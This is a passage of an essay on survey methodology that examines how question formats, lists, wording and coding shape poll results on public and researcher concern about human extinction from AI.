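| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| AI | 9% | 17% | 3.0% | 8.5% |

Climate change received about 19% of the answers in both surveys, so its 20-point advantage in the open-ended one disappears. The shares for pandemics and cosmic events also change little. Nuclear war's share doubles, probably because people who would have written "war" found only nuclear war on YouGov's list. Counting all mentions of war together raises the open-ended figure from 14% to about 25%, close to the list's 27.5%. AI is the exception, with a share nearly three times as large when it was on the list.

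The adjustment is rough because it treats a person's third answer like the first two. People probably write down the most obvious causes first, and in 2024 AI was rarely the most obvious. If AI came up mainly as a third answer, fewer than 6% of people would have named it in a survey with two spaces, and the true effect of the list is larger than the table shows.

Timing may account for part of the gap. YouGov ran its poll just after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, when the subject was in the headlines, and Elsey and Moss ran theirs more than a year later. The earlier YouGov polls also show that listing AI was not enough to make many people choose it. Only 5% of Britons picked "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016 and 7% in February 2022. AI was the only cause to gain over the next 15 months, so people seem to have needed a reason to take the option seriously.

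### Why people might pick AI but not name it

Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations for the gap and describe both as speculative. AI may not come to mind when people think about how humanity could end, even though they find it plausible once they see it. Or they may think of it but leave it out because they believe it would look silly. Choosing AI from a pollster's list doesn't carry that risk, since the pollster has already treated it as an acceptable answer.

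How to interpret the 9% depends on which explanation is right. If AI doesn't occur to people, 9% is a reasonable estimate of how many had it in mind, and some of the 17% first thought of it during the survey. If people are embarrassed to mention it, the open-ended question misses some who were already worried.

An experiment could test whether respondents leave out AI because they are embarrassed to name it or because they don't think of it. Researchers could tell a random half of their respondents that unusual answers are welcome, without mentioning AI. Embarrassed respondents should then name AI more often, while the reassurance should have little effect on people who hadn't thought of it. Researchers could also ask what other people would say, since someone who hides a view may still attribute it to others.

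Rethink Priorities tried something close to this second approach with 2,444 Americans in April 2023. An estimated 9% of adults considered extinction from AI within ten years at least moderately likely. When asked what share of the population held that view, respondents guessed 18% on average, with a median of 13%. Embarrassment would produce this pattern, but people also often overestimate the size of small groups, and few had ever had to answer a question like this one. Rethink Priorities could not tell these possibilities apart. Embarrassment may explain some of the gap between 9% and 18%, but probably not all of it.

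### Experiments with two versions of one question

The British surveys differed in year, panel and wording as well as in format. Researchers can isolate the effect of format by asking a random half of a sample an open-ended version of a question and the other half a closed version.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran many such experiments for *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). One asked what was most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. With a list of options, 61.5% of people chose "to think for themselves". Without one, only 4.6% gave an answer that coders could put in that category. Many people probably valued independent thinking already but, without the list, mentioned something else or used words that coders put in another category. "Common sense" and "a good education" might both come from people who would have chosen "to think for themselves"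 from the list.

A list can also discourage answers that aren't on it. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center asked Americans which issue had mattered most to their vote. When interviewers read out five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% who named it in their own words. Only 8% of people who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, although they were free to do so, while 43% of people who answered without a list gave such an answer.

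Schuman and Jacqueline Scott published a more extreme test in *Science* in 1987. They asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. The closed version deliberately listed four problems that people rarely mentioned, which were the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion and pollution. It also invited people to name a different problem. In the open-ended version, 2.4% named one of the four, compared with 60% in the closed version, including 32% who chose public schools.

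YouGov's extinction list is much less distorting than Schuman and Scott's, though their result is sometimes a reason to distrust lists in general. Schuman and Scott left out all the popular answers, so someone worried about unemployment had to reject the whole list. YouGov's list included nuclear war, so people worried about that didn't have to choose AI instead.

A second experiment in the same article is closer to the case of AI. Schuman and Scott asked people to name an especially important national or world event or change from the previous 50 years. Fewer than 2% named the invention of the computer unprompted, but about 30% chose it from a list of five that also included the Second World War, the Vietnam War and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Without the list, many people presumably searched their memories for wars and political events and didn't realize that an invention could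 count.

This suggests a third explanation for the British gap. People may know about the danger from AI without thinking of AI as the kind of thing the question asks for. The Existential Risk Observatory's cause question makes this more likely because it asks for "events", and AI is a technology. A list containing nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence shows people that AI counts as an answer. Researchers could test the explanation by asking for "events, trends or technologies" instead, but a rise in mentions of AI would be ambiguous because the word "technologies" would also remind people of AI.

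### Six American figures from the same month

Three polls of Americans about human extinction, all from April 2023, produced different results. YouGov surveyed 1,000 adult citizens about nine possible causes, a list drawn partly from an earlier open-ended question. Rethink Priorities asked how likely extinction was over two periods, then had people choose the single most likely cause from a list. The Observatory ran the second wave of its open-ended survey.

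| Question about AI | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | 46% at least somewhat concerned |
| How likely is AI to end the human race? | YouGov | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| How likely is extinction from AI within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Which three events could cause extinction within 100 years? | The Observatory | 12% named AI |
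| How likely is extinction from AI within ten years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Which listed cause is the most likely? | Rethink Priorities | 4% chose AI |

The lowest figure comes from a question with a list, so supplying options does not by itself make a result high. It matters more whether respondents have to choose between AI and other causes. In a rating question, they can express concern about every cause. In Rethink Priorities' single-choice question, 42% chose nuclear war. Someone who put extinction from AI at 30% and from nuclear war at 35% would have chosen nuclear war, and the result would not have reflected their very high estimate for AI.

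The Observatory's 12% and Rethink Priorities' 4% are also closer than they look. If the Observatory's respondents named three events each, AI made up about 4% of the events they named. Both samples came from Prolific, though only Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to match the population. For that month at least, there is no sign that listing AI increased its share of the answers.

The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Rethink Priorities points out that people may take it to mean how likely extinction is, how bad it would be or how anxious they feel. When it asked about daily life, an estimated 72% of adults worried little or not at all about the negative effects of AI. That question covered all negative effects, including lost jobs, so a large share of the people who told YouGov they were concerned about extinction evidently didn't spend much time worrying about AI.

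### More concern about each cause than about extinction

Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race. About 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Yet later in the same questionnaire, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so.

The discrepancy is larger when the nine causes are taken together, because 83% of people were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of them. At least 40% of Americans must therefore have expressed concern about a particular way for humanity to end after declining to express concern about humanity ending. The nine figures add up to an average of just over four causes of concern per person.

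YouGov calls the pattern an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a broader event that includes it. For example, an engineered pandemic this year can't be more likely than a pandemic of any kind this year. Strictly, the fallacy applies to judgments of probability, and concern isn't one. Someone who strongly dislikes nuclear weapons might answer "concerned" to any question about them, whether it mentioned extinction or the destruction of a single city.

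Answers to YouGov's likelihood questions show a similar pattern, but they don't prove that respondents committed a fallacy either. In the poll, 51% of Americans considered extinction at least somewhat likely within a thousand years, while 70% considered nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to cause it. The question about nuclear weapons had no time limit, so a person could consistently expect them to cause extinction, but only after more than a thousand years.

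Earlier questions about AI don't seem to explain the high figure either. A few days before, YouGov had put the concern question to 20,810 adults after asking whether AI would surpass human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in AI development. The pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The newer poll dropped those two questions, asked about extinction in general first and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible. The total was 46% in both polls. Something in the concern question itself probably raised concern about AI above concern about extinction in general.

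### Why a detailed description seems more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an explanation for results like these in *Support Theory*, a 1994 paper in *Psychological Review*. They argued that people judge the likelihood of a description of an event, and that two descriptions of the same event can therefore receive different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person. The judged probability of a hypothesis A rather than its alternative B is:

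P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. The theory's main assumption is that breaking A into separate possibilities tends to increase its total support. If A consists of two possibilities that can't both happen, A1 and A2, then:

s(A) ≤ s(A1) + s(A2)

Suppose someone gives "AI causes human extinction this century" a support of 2 and "it doesn't" a support of 8. The judged probability of extinction is 2/(2 + 8), or 20%. A pollster then describes the first possibility as "AI causes extinction by releasing a virus, by starting a nuclear war or in some other way". If the person gives each of the three parts a support of 1, the probability rises to 3/(3 + 8), or about 27%. The person has learned nothing new about AI, but the longer description brought to mind possibilities that the shorter one didn't mention.

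Tversky and Koehler tested the idea by asking 120 Stanford students about causes of death. Some students estimated the probability that a death was due to natural causes, giving an average of 58%. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate averaged 32%, while separate estimates for accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes added up to 53%. Together, the separate estimates came to 126% of all deaths, when the total should be 100%.

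American polls from 2026 show a similar pattern for technology. Early in the year, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 41% were at least somewhat concerned. This category includes AI, engineered viruses and nuclear weapons, yet it drew less concern than AI alone had in 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports a later poll in which 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI. In the earlier poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology in general. The groups don't match exactly, and concern may have risen between the polls, but the broader question should have produced higher numbers if people had considered everything it covered.

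Support theory also explains why an "other" option doesn't make up for a missing cause. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown this in 1978 with fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. They gave people a tree of reasons why a car might not start, including battery, fuel system and ignition problems and a last branch for "all other problems", and asked how often each would be responsible.

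People who saw the full tree attributed about 8% of failures to the last branch, "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without three of the main branches. Judging by the first group's answers, the second should have attributed about 47% of failures to "all other problems", because the missing causes now belonged there. They attributed only 14% to it and assigned about five sixths of the missing probability to the causes still listed. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

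When YouGov gave Americans lists of possible extinction causes in 2025, between 5% and 7% chose "other". The fault-tree result suggests that this understates how many people would give an unlisted cause if they had to name one themselves. The British survey contains several possible examples of such causes, including overpopulation, famine and non-nuclear war. A person who would have written "overpopulation" may see nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic on the list, find all three reasonable and not consider anything else.

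### Supplying the pathway as well

The choice between these two formats matters just as much when pollsters ask how AI might cause harm. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but that another worry about how models might cause harm was more common. A Quinnipiac University poll from the same month made Americans choose which concerned them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity.

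The CBS result suggests that most Americans fear AI acting by itself, while 33% of Quinnipiac's respondents put autonomous AI first. The two findings are compatible, because people can worry about both routes and still find one more worrying. Quinnipiac's figure is therefore a poor measure of how many would worry about autonomous AI if they didn't have to choose.

Neither poll measured how people thought AI would kill anyone. "People using AI to do harm" specifies who starts the harm but not the means, which could be a virus, a cyberattack or a nuclear launch. Both questions also asked about harm, which is much less severe than extinction, so a respondent who chose human misuse may have been thinking of fraud.

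Quinnipiac's question also shows how a list can make respondents appear to have a pathway in mind. About 85% chose one of the two routes, 12% offered no opinion, and 2% volunteered that neither people nor AI agents would harm humanity. Someone with a vague fear of AI could choose an option without ever having thought about either route. Asked an open-ended question, the same person might have written "it just scares me", which a coder could have marked as naming no mechanism. The two-option results can't distinguish that person from someone who has spent years thinking about engineered viruses.

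If a pollster offered a list of specific mechanisms, such as nuclear war, an engineered virus and armed robots, few people would fail to choose one, but their answers would mostly reflect the pollster's list. The fault-tree experiment suggests that people would also give too little weight to unlisted routes, such as AI systems taking over food supplies or people gradually losing control of their institutions. Adding those routes would reduce this problem, but according to support theory, each plausible mechanism on the list could make extinction itself seem more likely. The pollster would therefore have to ask for the overall probability before showing any of them.

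Pollsters could measure how much the list contributes by randomly assigning respondents to two groups. One group would describe a pathway in its own words and then choose from the list, while the other would see only the list. If the two groups chose similar options, but many people in the first group had written no mechanism, the pollsters would know that the list had supplied one. Comparing each person's written answer with their later choice would show which mechanisms people adopt most readily when they have none of their own.

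### Do lists exaggerate the fear of AI?

When pollsters ask directly about AI, large shares of people now say they are concerned or see a risk. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), in The Express Tribune, reports a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults from the same month. In that poll, 17% considered it almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, for a total of 63%. In Britain, YouGov found in December 2025 that 75% were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity.

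These figures are roughly double the 34% of Americans who named AI in the Observatory's latest wave. Direct questions may exaggerate concern, since people also express concern about causes that almost nobody takes seriously. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which asked a similar population to pick up to three causes from a list, only 2% chose aliens. Apparently, many people answering a rating question will express mild concern about something they don't regard as a leading danger. Some of the concern about AI is presumably of the same kind, though the 46% for AI in 2023 was well above the 25% for aliens.

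When respondents have to choose between causes, the evidence of exaggeration is much weaker. If people chose options merely because they saw them, more than 3% would have chosen zombies and more than 2% aliens. On the same list, 16% chose AI. It is more troubling that 11% of Americans chose "the bees dying out", which tied with AI at 17% in the 2023 British poll. Elsey and Moss did not need a separate code for bees when they sorted free answers to the cause question, so very few people can have mentioned them. A list can evidently turn an idea that rarely comes to mind into a fairly common answer, provided the idea sounds plausible.

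In recent American polls, however, supplying the list no longer seems to favour AI. The Observatory's 24% from December 2025 is higher than the 16% who chose AI from YouGov's list that August. A month after the August poll, YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) found only 12%, in a questionnaire that began with God, the Bible and the end of the world. That four-point fall is at the edge of what chance would produce, so the religious questions may not have caused it.

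The number of answers again explains most of the difference. If the Observatory's respondents named three events each, AI made up 8% of the events named. YouGov's respondents chose about 2.1 causes each in August, and AI made up just under 8% of those choices. In September its share was about 6%. The comparison is imperfect because the Observatory doesn't weight its Prolific sample and asks about the next 100 years, while YouGov sets no time limit. A time limit may favour AI over asteroids, which most people would expect to be a danger mainly in the distant future.

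The British and American results could both be right if AI has become easier to recall. A list should add the most mentions of a cause when people find it plausible but don't think of it themselves, as seems to have happened in Britain in 2023 and 2024. Once AI comes to mind as readily as a pandemic, listing it adds little. If so, some of the rise from 7% to 34% in the Observatory's trend could come from people who would have chosen AI from a list all along but have only recently begun to think of it unprompted.

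Defenders of closed questions can therefore argue that free answers undercount belief, since people may take AI seriously as a cause of extinction and still leave it off a list of three. People also need reminding of heart disease and cancer when they estimate how many deaths have natural causes, but that doesn't mean they doubt that these diseases kill people.

Older research on politics gives some support to the other side. Geer (1991), in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, tested experimentally whether open-ended answers reflect the concerns that matter to people, and found that on balance they do. Geer (1988), in *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, had found that almost everyone answered open-ended questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the subject rather than unable to answer. These findings may not carry over to extinction, which is less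 familiar to most people than the politics Geer studied. If they do, leaving AI out of an answer is weak evidence that a person doesn't consider it important, but it can't be evidence that the person rejects the idea.

The objection to lists is strongest when a pollster presents the 73% or the 63% as the share of people who already feared extinction from AI before the survey. Free answers can also mislead, especially when someone treats the other 66% of the Observatory's respondents as unaware of the danger. To find out how many people who don't name AI still have a settled view of it, a pollster could ask for causes first and probabilities second, then ask the same people again a month later. Those who never named AI but gave it a similar probability both times would have a belief that the open-ended question missed. If their estimates changed at random, they had probably formed an opinion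 on the spot when first asked about AI.

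## How people explained disagreeing that AI extinction is a priority

Pollsters can also influence written answers by giving people a statement to react to. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal ...". In early June, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults whether they agreed with it. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that 59% of the public agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers.

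For this follow-up, Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, none of whom had taken its earlier AI surveys. They read the statement, rated their agreement, and were then asked to "briefly describe" why they agreed, disagreed or did neither. The coders coded only the comments of the 342 people who disagreed, which Rethink Priorities reports as 31.2% of respondents. It did not weight this sample, so the 31.2% is not evidence that disagreement had risen from 26%.

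Lance Bush coded the comments, and David Moss then reviewed the codes and coded the comments himself. As in the British survey, the final check was not independent, and Rethink Priorities published no kappa. A comment could receive several codes. The coders went by what people wrote, not what it implied, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as denying that AI would cause extinction.

The numbers of people in the table are calculated from the published shares.

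| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | People | What the objection is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 123 | The ranking |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | 80 | The conclusion |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% | 74 | The timing |
| AI will be under our control | 8.8% | 30 | How AI could do it |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 30 | Varies |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 17 | How AI could do it |
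| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | 10 | The conclusion |
| AI isn't physical | 0.6% | 2 | How AI could do it |

With 342 people, the top figure has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the second and third themes could easily swap places in another sample. Some comments count under two themes, including 27 that combined "other priorities" with "not yet". Allowing for the published overlaps, at least 13 comments fit none of the eight themes.

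### Objections to how AI could do it

No more than 48 people, or 14% of those who disagreed, objected to the way AI would cause extinction. Most of them doubted that AI could start the process. One wrote that "AI will always rely on humans," and another expected that "It will only do as programed." A third, who admitted not fully understanding AI, couldn't see why the computer "cannot just be shut off". Some comments about capability concerned motive instead. One respondent thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because AI systems "don't experience actual emotion". Only two comments disputed the means AI would use, both on the grounds that AI isn't physical, and one of those also asked why AI would want people extinct.

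All of these people seem to have pictured a machine acting by itself, usually one that would have to want to take over. AI's reliance on humans would not reassure someone who imagined a terrorist using AI to design a virus, because a human would already be helping it. A few respondents did think about misuse, but they had lesser harms in mind. One mentioned fraud, and another, who called the risk of extinction overblown, saw much more danger in governments using the technology on their own people than in a rogue AI. The published comments are a selection, so they don't show how many of the 342 thought of extinction only as something a rogue AI would do.

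The 14% may also be too low, because some of the "not yet" comments are about capability. One respondent wrote that AI is "not intelligent enough to actually make its own decisions", and another described having trouble getting Siri to take dictation. If all the "not yet" comments were about capability, the share for "not capable" would be about 27% instead of 5%. But others gave only a timeframe, such as "years, decades, if not a century off". One person recalled writing a research paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and noted that 39 years had passed.

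Rethink Priorities found it striking that many people treated AI's current limits as reason enough not to worry now. These respondents may have had other reasons they didn't mention, such as that AI will improve slowly or that there will be time to respond. They were judging the AI of 2023, and fewer people would probably give the same answer today.

### Objections to the ranking and flat denials

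In the June poll, 26% of adults disagreed with the statement, and Rethink Priorities estimated that 13% would put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly zero. Even if all of that 13% disagreed with the statement, half of those who disagreed would still have thought extinction was possible, though some may have thought it extremely unlikely.

Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a more recent poll of 3,008 registered voters, from June 2026. In it, 27% considered it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought AI could cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. Voters could list only two issues, even fewer than the three allowed in the cause question, so the result doesn't show that this quarter were indifferent, although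 the title suggests they were.

People who commented on ranking said little about how AI would cause deaths. They mostly described threats they considered worse or more immediate. Two compared the speed of the threats without saying how AI would kill anyone. One expected environmental change to cause extinction "way way sooner" than AI could even begin to try. The other wrote that war could "wipe us out in an instant", in a comment otherwise about AI's lack of intelligence.

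Flat denials are even less informative about which pathway a respondent had in mind, since someone who writes only that AI won't cause extinction might be rejecting armed robots, engineered viruses or any route at all. About ten of the 80 people under this theme also received the code for "not yet" or "not capable", which at least indicates why they were doubtful. Those who mentioned science fiction were mostly explaining where the fear comes from. One wrote, "I think these people watch a little too many sci fi movies", which is a guess about why others are worried and would apply equally well to any pathway.

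The benefits theme doesn't belong with any of these groups, because it includes people who mentioned benefits for different reasons and disagreed about the danger. One respondent accepted that AI has "damaging power" and needs controlling like nuclear weapons, but expected it to improve daily life. Another thought there was no risk of extinction and that AI might help humanity survive.

### How the statement shaped the answers

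Agreeing with the statement means accepting several claims, including that AI poses a risk of extinction, that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and that the risk belongs with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew Research Center advises pollsters to ask about one thing at a time, because answers to questions that combine several are hard to interpret. A person could accept the first two claims and disagree with the statement only because of the third.

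Many people objected to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Another found it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war" and disagreed only somewhat. Rethink Priorities points out that people may take the comparison to mean that AI is exactly as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or just that it should be among the risks governments work on. Only the first reading requires ranking AI level with nuclear war, and the coders could rarely have known which reading a respondent had in mind.

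The comparison also treats nuclear war and pandemics as separate risks from AI, although AI might kill people through either one. One respondent considered "pandemics and nuclear war" to be "much more dangerous than AI taking over". That is a natural reply to the statement, but it doesn't account for an AI system starting a nuclear war or a person using AI to create a pandemic. A respondent with either pathway in mind would have had to object that the risks being compared overlap, and none of the published comments does so.

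But the comparison can't account for the whole 36%, because climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, came up particularly often. The word "priority" alone may make people think of whatever they consider more urgent.

The share also depends on respondents' age. Among disagreeing respondents below the median age of 30, 43.3% mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older ones. If three quarters of the Americans who disagree were in the older group, the overall figure would be about 32%. Rethink Priorities found this age difference while exploring the data and recommends confirming it with a larger sample. The evidence for it (p = 0.0027) is still much stronger than the evidence that older people were more likely to deny extinction (28.4% versus 19.1%, p = 0.048). When two age groups are compared on eight themes, there is roughly a one in three chance of getting at least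 one p-value as low as 0.048 by luck.

To measure the effect of the comparison, a pollster would have to show half the sample the statement without it. Rethink Priorities ran a similar test on a different subject in its 2025 Pulse survey. About 1,400 people saw a statement of concern about problems such as algorithmic bias and privacy violations, and about as many saw a version that put these problems ahead of more speculative harms. Average agreement, on a scale from −3 to +3, was 1.4 without the contrast and 1.0 with it. A comparison can evidently reduce support for a statement. But agreeing with this one meant ranking some risks above others, which is a stronger position than placing them "alongside" each other, and the survey didn't collect reasons.

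AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found a much larger gap. In it, 84% agreed and 7% disagreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed. The lack of a comparison with other risks may have increased agreement, but so may three more years of AI development, and losing control is a much milder outcome than extinction. In the same poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. This doesn't show how many still believe, like the respondent in 2023, that people could simply turn a dangerous AI off. Voters might want a guarantee because they doubt that a switch exists, or because it sounds like a sensible precaution.

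### The comments that nobody coded

The other 759 people in the follow-up agreed, took neither side or had no opinion. Rethink Priorities did not formally code their comments. It says the comments from people who agreed seemed less informative because many simply repeated that AI was a risk, as in "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously." People who took neither side mostly expressed uncertainty.

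The wording probably encouraged this too. The statement takes the risk of extinction for granted, so people who agree can repeat it and feel they have answered the question, while those who disagree have to find fault with something. Some people may also have agreed mostly out of politeness, since Pew Research Center notes that less educated and less informed people are more likely to agree with statements in surveys.

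These comments show that some people who agreed gave no mechanism when asked for their reasons. The word "many" reflects an impression rather than a count, so we can't tell how many people did this. They may still have had a mechanism in mind, since Rethink Priorities asked only for reasons.

Reversing the objections doesn't show why other people agreed with the statement. That 8.8% trusted humans to stay in control doesn't imply that a similar share of those who agreed feared losing it. People who agreed may not even have thought extinction was likely. In the June poll, half of adults put its probability at about 15% or less, yet 59% agreed with the statement, so at least 9% did both. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk,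 their median estimate was around 50%, though the question also covered permanent disempowerment, and 93% agreed with the same statement. Someone who puts the probability at 5% might agree as a precaution, while someone who puts it at 50% might agree out of alarm, and a poll that records only agreement can't distinguish them.

Some people may agree with a statement by overlooking the part they don't accept. Behr, Braun and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Testing the Validity of Gender Ideology Items by Implementing Probing Questions* by asking 1,023 Germans to explain their answers to a statement about sharing housework and childcare equally. They built on earlier research in which some people with traditional views had agreed with egalitarian statements by ignoring parts of them. Similarly, a person might endorse the Center for AI Safety's statement because they think AI needs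 regulating or nuclear war is terrible, without believing that AI could end humanity. Reading people's explanations can help identify such cases, but Behr and colleagues warn that people can't always explain their attitudes, and Rethink Priorities acknowledges that the reasons it collected may be rationalisations.

People on opposite sides of a question also sometimes give similar reasons. *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) describes a survey that asks 11 Americans a day whether they support further development of AI, then asks both supporters and opponents why. By the end of May 2026, 5,965 of 8,551 people had written something, and anyone can download the answers. One person who somewhat agreed with developing AI worried that society would use it to "further enslave the majority of the population", a concern an opponent could easily have raised.

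The same may be true of the statement about extinction. Many people who agreed with it might also consider climate change more urgent. If 36% of those who agreed had also mentioned other priorities, the most common theme among those who disagreed would not explain their disagreement. At Dewitt and colleagues' pace, coding the remaining 759 comments would take about four hours.

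## Two surveys that asked what worries people about AI

Rethink Priorities collected reasons from people who had just read a statement about extinction. Pew Research Center surveyed the American public and University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers, using more general open-ended questions about AI's risks that didn't mention extinction. Two of their results seem to bear on extinction. Among Americans who see high risks from AI, 17% mentioned human control over it, while only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Both figures depend heavily on how the coders grouped the answers.

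### Why Americans rate AI's risks as high

In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults from a panel that it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, report that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked 1,515 of these people, those in a random half of the sample, for the main reason for their rating. It did not ask the 26% of adults who rated the risks as medium.

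Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025) gives the full list of codes.

| Theme | Share | Codes within the theme |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, laziness or less thinking 22%; harm to education and art 4%; making us less human 3%; loss of social connection 2%; less creativity 1% |
| Inaccurate information | 18% | Hard to tell what is real 11%; misinformation 6%; AI mistakes 3% |
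| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over 9%; no control over AI 8% |
| Use for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking | 11% | |
| Job loss | 9% | |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven 6%; companies 2%; data 1% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | Privacy or security 3%; safety 2% |
| Unknown interaction with AI | 2% | |
| Harm to the environment | 2% | |
| Inequality | 2% | |
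| General dislike of AI | 1% | |
| Other | 6% | |
| Unclear | 4% | |
| No answer | 16% | |

The codes include one for AI taking over but none for extinction. Coders would presumably have put an answer like "it will kill us all" under "AI taking over", safety or "other", and the published shares don't show how many people gave such answers.

These 1,515 people represent the 57% of adults who see high risks, so the 9% who mentioned AI taking over are about 5% of all adults, and the 17% for control are about 10%. The totals behind the 9% and 17% include people who left the box blank. Of those who wrote something, about 11% mentioned AI taking over.

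### What people meant by control

Kennedy and colleagues illustrate the control theme with an answer about government. A man in his sixties wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI" and that this would make it very hard to put policies and laws in place. He expected upheaval, but he didn't describe machines seizing power or anyone dying.

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the theme in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit whose podcast often covers the dangers of AI. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, called it "loss of control of AI". AI safety researchers use that term for when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Pew's label is "Concerns over human control of AI", which also covers weak regulation. Wiblin did ask what respondents had meant, since the phrase could mean many things.

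Yam replied by quoting an answer that one of her colleagues had tagged as a Terminator scenario. The respondent wrote that scientists don't fully understand AI and that it had "already surpassed human intellect", which was "scary and dangerous". The respondent may well have been picturing machines turning on people, but the colleague had to infer that. Rethink Priorities, whose rule was to go by what people wrote, might have counted the same answer as distrust of an unproven technology.

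According to Yam, a notable share of the answers mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A film title could describe a complete pathway, because in the *Terminator* films a military AI starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. It could also just mean that AI will get out of hand. Yam had never seen *2001* but knew that it involved a supercomputer gone wrong, and some respondents may know just as little about the films. Pew's list has no code for film references, so "a notable share" is the only published indication of how common they were.

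Some respondents may have been thinking of control over their own lives. Earlier in the questionnaire, Pew had asked how much control they had over whether AI was used in their lives and whether they wanted more. Sixty-one percent said they wanted more, and some of them could easily have repeated the point when asked why the risks were high.

The two larger themes also followed closed questions on the same subjects. Pew had asked how important it was to be able to tell AI-made content from human work. Shortly before the risk question, it had also asked how concerned people were that using AI would make them worse at doing things on their own. About half were extremely or very concerned, and that concern was the most common theme in the written answers. This pattern fits Pew's warning about question order.

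The earlier questions may not have produced the ranking, since Pew presumably asked about these subjects because people already cared about them. Erosion of human abilities was also the most common reason, at 32%, among 421 people in the other half of the sample who explained why they rated AI's benefits as low. But they had answered the same closed questions first, so their answers don't show whether the question order mattered. Pew could test this by asking a random half of a future sample for their reasons at the start of the questionnaire. If the order did matter, the original survey may have understated how many people would mention takeover, because none of the published questions before the risk question raised it.

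### How UCL coded 3,718 researchers' worries

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked people who work on AI a shorter question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In the summer of 2024, they emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted papers in AI-related categories of a large online repository. The list included researchers from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it. Of the 4,260 people whose responses they analysed, 542 (12.7%) left this question blank, so the coded results are based on 3,718 answers.

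The team coded the answers by hand after a trial of topic-modelling software proved unhelpful. One researcher sorted 10% of the answers into 65 draft codes, grouped under 35 broader headings. The team discussed and refined these, then coded all the answers using 51 codes, with up to three per answer. The final codes include one for answers that don't address the question and one for answers saying nothing worried the respondent.

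Ananya Karanam was the primary coder. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the codes, but argues that the team's knowledge of current debates helped it notice distinctions that software might miss. A coder from outside the field might not recognise researchers' jargon, such as "alignment", which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. But a knowledgeable coder may also read a familiar argument into a vague answer, as Yam's colleague perhaps did. O'Donovan and colleagues published the codes with short definitions and examples, which is more than most teams do, but they report no measure of agreement between coders.

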